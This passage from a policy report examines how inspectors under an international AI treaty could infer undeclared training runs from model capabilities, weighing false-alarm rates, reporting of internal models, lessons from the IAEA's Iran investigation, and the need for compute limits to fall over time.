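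Losing those publications would also make later checks less accurate, because inspectors learn how much honest developers differ in efficiency by comparing published models. If developers stopped publishing the most efficient ones, the rest would differ less in efficiency, and inspectors might conclude that the sixfold advantage Mertens and colleagues found in about one model in ten was almost impossible. The next honest developer to publish such a model would then face even more suspicion.

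Publishing a model's weights can expose its developer, as the search for hardware fingerprints has already shown. DePue could look for traces of Blackwell chips only in models with published weights. Even if the developers of those models broke no law, the attention gives others a reason to keep their weights private or to remove the traces before publishing.

Requiring reports on private models too would reduce the penalty for openness. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends recording when each model is announced, when customers can use it online, when its weights are released and when particular groups can run it. An agreement on training compute would also need the date when training ended, because the other dates all depend on the developer's decision to release.

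Current rules only partly address unreleased models. Charnock and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models asks for a description of how a model has been used, including in developing other models. Neither specifies what developers should disclose about internal models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that the unclear boundary between exempt research and regulated deployment could let companies avoid obligations for systems they use every day. A treaty could avoid this gap by basing the duty to report on training compute, whatever the developer later does with the model.

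Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report how their internal models relate to public ones, how the internal models score on a few benchmarks, and what share of the company's internal computing for running models they use. An inspector would learn from these details that a stronger private model existed and roughly how heavily staff relied on it. Developers worry that such reports would reveal a new training run to competitors well before release, so under the proposal they would give sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties and publish only summaries. Under a treaty, the regulator might belong to the state under suspicion, so outside inspectors would need access to the same reports. They would also need a way to check for models the developer had left out.

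## How strong is the evidence, and what could it justify under a treaty?

If a model looks too capable for its declared compute, the chance that its developer broke an agreement goes up. How far it goes up depends on how often honest developers also produce such models. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

chance of a violation after an alarm = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

An alarm is a finding that the model looks too capable. The prior chance of a violation is p, the detection rate d is the share of violations that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of honest cases that set one off.

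Suppose the prior chance of a violation is 10%, the detection rate is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 38%. Out of 1,000 cases, 100 are violations and 900 are honest. Alarms go off for 90 of the violations and 342 of the honest cases. Since 90 of the 432 alarms are real, an alarm raises the chance of a violation from 10% to about 21%. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, there are 45 false alarms, and an alarm raises the chance to about 67%.

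These rates are illustrative. The 38% is the average false-alarm rate of the program that Ho and colleagues tested for spotting accelerations in AI progress. Nobody has measured the rates for hidden training, because there are no confirmed cases to test a method on. The 90% detection rate is also a high estimate, since a state can keep its model private. If violators released only half of their models, the detection rate would fall to 45%, and an alarm would raise the chance of a violation to just 12% or 50%.

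Two governments can reason correctly from the same model and reach very different conclusions, because the result depends as much on their initial estimates as on the test. At the 5% false-alarm rate, a friendly government that initially put the probability of undeclared training at 1% would raise it to 15%, while a suspicious rival that started at 30% would raise it to 89%.

### How large a lie would show

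An inspector can reduce false alarms by ignoring small discrepancies, but will miss more violations as a result. Two earlier results give a rough idea of this trade-off, assuming that honest developers' efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and that the inspector has estimated the average correctly.

| Source of the spread | Cut-off for 5% false alarms | Understatement needed for 90% detection |
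|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, one benchmark | 11-fold | 70-fold |
| Epoch AI's hidden-compute test, several benchmarks | 4-fold | 11-fold |

The better pair of rates in the example is therefore realistic only when a state understates its compute by a very large factor. A state that used three times its declared compute would set off the alarm only about 20% to 40% of the time.

The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of models a state releases. If each honestly declared model has an independent 5% chance of triggering a false alarm, a state that releases 20 of them has a 64% chance of triggering at least one.

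### Adding a second sign

Suppose the inspector also finds signs of an undeclared data centre, and such signs turn up in half of violating states and 5% of honest ones. They are ten times as likely in a violating state, so finding them multiplies the odds of a violation by ten.

| False-alarm rate of the capability test | Chance after the capability alarm | Chance after the second sign as well |
|---|---|---|
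| 38% | 21% | 72% |
| 5% | 67% | 95% |

Even the poor test becomes useful when combined with signs of a hidden data centre, but only if honest states with surprising models are no more likely than other honest states to show those signs.

A second set of benchmarks would not meet this condition, because a better training method raises scores on both sets. If the second set flagged 95% of the violators and 80% of the honest states that the first set had flagged, the chance that a flagged state was a violator would rise only from 21% to 24%.

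Other links are harder to notice. A state with a booming AI industry is more likely than most to have both a surprising model and a lot of unexplained construction. Two analysts may also have used the same source. For example, Amodei's estimate of DeepSeek's spending relied on SemiAnalysis's published chip count.

### After the training is finished

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. He argues that detecting a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied provides "information, not a warning". Capability tests have this weakness because they need a finished model.

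The training itself may not take long. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of runs above 10²² FLOP. They calculate that 1,000 H100 chips would reach the upper limit in about 12 days, and 10,000 chips in 1.2 days. The draft gives a state 36 hours just to acknowledge another state's concern, which is longer than the 10,000 chips would need.

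The violation is also hard to undo. *The Closing Window* argues that a state could not prove to others that it had deleted every copy of a model. The weights of the largest open models take up only about one terabyte, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different chips and saves intermediate versions. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Other states would therefore have to monitor the chips the developer could use to run the model, and a copy might already have left the site.

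Capability evidence is more useful for deciding how to respond to a first violation than for preventing it. It might help prevent the next one, since the chips and staff behind the model are probably still in place. It might also deter a state that wants to sell its model or use it openly.

### Uranium particles in Iran

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in 2003, when Iran gave an innocent explanation for suspicious traces at Natanz, a pilot plant where it was installing centrifuges. These machines spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope used in reactors and bombs. Iran said that no nuclear material had entered the plant before inspectors took their first samples. But the samples contained particles of highly enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's August 2003 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*. The agency gave Iran the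 results on 11 June, and in August Iran replied that the particles must have come from imported centrifuge parts.

The inspectors tested this explanation by sampling the parts. They had found two types of highly enriched uranium and differences between centrifuge casings, so they asked whether the casings had different manufacturing histories. According to the IAEA's November 2003 report, Iran listed its imported and home-made components in October and identified the batches it blamed. Inspectors then sampled all the major components and some of the manufacturing equipment.

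They also needed something from the supplier to compare the particles with. Goldschmidt (2005), reporting to the agency's board, said another member state had handed over centrifuge components on 21 May 2005. ElBaradei credited Pakistan's cooperation in the *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*, and said the results tended, "on balance", to support a foreign origin for most of the highly enriched uranium. Arms Control Wonk (2005), a specialist blog, quoted the same finding from an agency report that September, 27 months after Iran had received the first results.

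The Arms Control Association noted that the IAEA could not reach a definite conclusion about the remaining particles. In early 2006, the agency was still investigating the low-enriched particles and some of the highly enriched ones (IAEA, 2006).

The particles were only one of several matters on which Iran offered an explanation, and the explanations did not all hold up.

| Iran's explanation | How the IAEA examined it | Outcome |
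|---|---|---|
| Some depleted uranium came from imported containers | Compared it with samples taken in the countries of origin | Judged possible within about two weeks |
| Highly enriched particles came from imported centrifuge parts | Sampled parts in Iran and from a supplier country | Largely supported after about two years |
| Engineers developed the centrifuges without testing them on uranium gas | Asked centrifuge experts to assess the technology | Iran admitted tests about four months later |
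| 1.9 kg of missing uranium gas had probably leaked | Sampled the places where Iran had stored the cylinders | Iran admitted using the gas in those tests |

The dispute over testing is the closest parallel to inferring AI training from capabilities. Iran had said that its engineers relied on published information and computer simulations. The experts judged that nobody could have reached the level of technology at Natanz without tests on uranium gas. They correctly inferred an undeclared activity from the quality of the result.

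Iran was therefore largely truthful about where the particles came from but lied about its tests. Similarly, an AI company might really have distilled a foreign model and also carried out a secret training run, so an inspector could not rule out the run just by confirming the distillation.

The agency could work much faster when it already had reference samples. It had samples from the countries that had supplied the containers, but it had to wait until 2005 for the centrifuge parts. For AI, the equivalents are models for which inspectors have verified the training compute, and a foreign company's access records. An agreement could require states to collect these before any dispute begins.

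Nuclear inspectors had advantages that AI inspectors would lack. Uranium particles can survive a clean-up. Iran refused to allow sampling at a Tehran workshop in July 2003. By the time it agreed in August, it had considerably altered the building, but the samples still contained enriched uranium. The experts also recognised the centrifuges as an early European design. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the minimum compute a given AI capability requires.

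AI also changes much faster than nuclear technology. If the compute needed for a capability falls sixfold a year, an honest developer could match a surprising model two years later with one thirty-sixth of the compute. By the end of an investigation as long as the one into Iran's nuclear program, the model would no longer be surprising.

In September 2003 the IAEA's board called on Iran to suspend enrichment and gave it until the end of October to correct its failures. Iran announced a suspension on 10 November, while the origin of the particles was still in doubt. A suspicion that does not justify punishment may therefore still lead to a temporary halt.

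### From a question to an inspection

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets out a series of possible responses. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would make the main decisions with help from a technical body.

| Response | Conditions in the draft | Is a surprising model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The state acknowledges the concern within 36 hours and explains within 5 days | Yes |
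| Closed technical sessions | The Council asks the technical body to hold them | Yes |
| Challenge inspection | Credible information about a suspected site and the Council's consensus; access within 24 hours; at most 20 a year in each state | Rarely, because it does not identify a site |
| Sanctions, extra monitoring or surrender of chips | The Council finds a violation | No |
| Sabotage, seizure or military force | Credible evidence of forbidden work towards superintelligence; a last resort except in emergencies | No |

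The answers in the last column come from weighing the chance of a violation against the harm of a mistake, and are not part of the draft. At a 21% chance, there are almost four innocent states for every guilty one, so a response is worthwhile only if it does nearly four times as much good against a guilty state as harm to an innocent one. A confidential question easily passes this test. Sanctions probably don't, and a military strike on an innocent state could start a war.

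A confidential explanation can also resolve a lot quickly. Within five days, a developer could supply details like the two settings that corrected Epoch's estimate for R1-Zero, though verifying them would take longer.

The consensus requirement is a serious weakness because either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites, however strong the evidence. Each country would also run its own verification effort, using everything the technical body collects. If one blocked an inspection, the other would probably still learn of the evidence and then have to decide what to do outside the Council.

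Daley also warns that the access that reassures one state can expose the other's secrets. A capability test avoids this at first, because the inspector needs only the public model. But an honest state may then have to disclose valuable training methods to clear itself, which gives its rivals a motive to exaggerate their suspicions.

Daley's historical example is the 1963 negotiation over a nuclear test ban. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not results from seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. States would have to make the same kind of judgement about how large a compute discrepancy justifies an inspection.

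Daley suggests that the two sides test verification methods together before their positions harden, using agreed assumptions and a panel they both trust. For capability evidence, the panel could train models with known amounts of compute, hide the figures from the analysts and count the analysts' mistakes. That would replace the illustrative error rates with measured ones. He also calls for a rapid challenge process and graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the loss of market access.

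### What a strict treaty would change

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would not need capability tests to check most declared runs. Before any run above 10²² FLOP, a state would have to give the technical body an estimate of the compute and access to its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run. Capability tests would therefore be most useful for finding undeclared runs.

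The draft would also make those tests more accurate. The technical body could test models from declared runs, whose compute has been verified, to give inspectors a reference for what a given amount of compute can achieve. The draft also forbids research that makes general-purpose training much more efficient, and permits only listed techniques in runs above 10²² FLOP. A state that explained a surprisingly capable model by saying its engineers had invented a better method might therefore be admitting to a different violation.

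Innocent explanations would remain. Distilling a model that existed before the agreement could produce a strong student model with little compute. Scher and colleagues also note that someone might find a new way of prompting an old model that greatly improves its results.

Older models create a bigger problem, because the draft lets people keep using them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights are public, took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train, ten times the proposed limit. If a state secretly trained a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP using similar methods, the model would probably be no better than V4-Pro, so its capabilities would not raise suspicion. An inspector with the weights could check whether the model descended from an older one. Without the weights, capability tests could expose a violation only if it produced a model better than those already in lawful use.

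### Why the limits would have to fall

*The Closing Window* argues that a fixed compute threshold becomes less protective as training becomes more efficient, because a developer can eventually train a dangerous model without crossing it. The threshold therefore has to come down. Greater efficiency also lets a developer use a smaller cluster, which inspectors may not be monitoring. If a single consumer chip were ever enough to train a dangerous model, limits on compute would probably stop working.

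The speed of this change depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. If 10²⁴ FLOP is the right limit at the start, keeping the same level of capability out of reach would require these reductions:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Limit after 1 year (FLOP) | Limit after 2 years (FLOP) | Time until the limit is 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² | 2.6 years |
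| 20-fold | 5.0 × 10²² | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 1.5 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 years |

The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored because they would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. They could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week.

The draft's restrictions on research are meant to slow this process. *The Closing Window* warns that they may fail, for example if researchers move to states that refuse to cooperate, or if AI systems learn to do the research themselves. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

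Lowering the compute limits would make capability evidence less reliable. Many more developers can afford a run of 10²² FLOP than one of 10²⁴, so inspectors would have more models to check and more false alarms to investigate. Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency varies most among small models, so inspectors would also wrongly suspect more developers.

A second sign of a violation would also be harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A hundred H100s could complete a run of 10²³ FLOP in about 12 days. An inspector might then have only capability evidence, which left the chance of a violation at 21% in the example with a 38% false-alarm rate.

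Uncertainty about the rate of progress would also make it harder to tell whether a model exceeded the limit. Suppose the limit has fallen to 5 × 10²² FLOP, and a state releases an undeclared model that would have taken 10²⁴ FLOP to train two years earlier. If progress has been threefold a year, the model took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP and exceeded the limit. If progress has been sixfold a year, it took about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, and the state's only offence was failing to report it.
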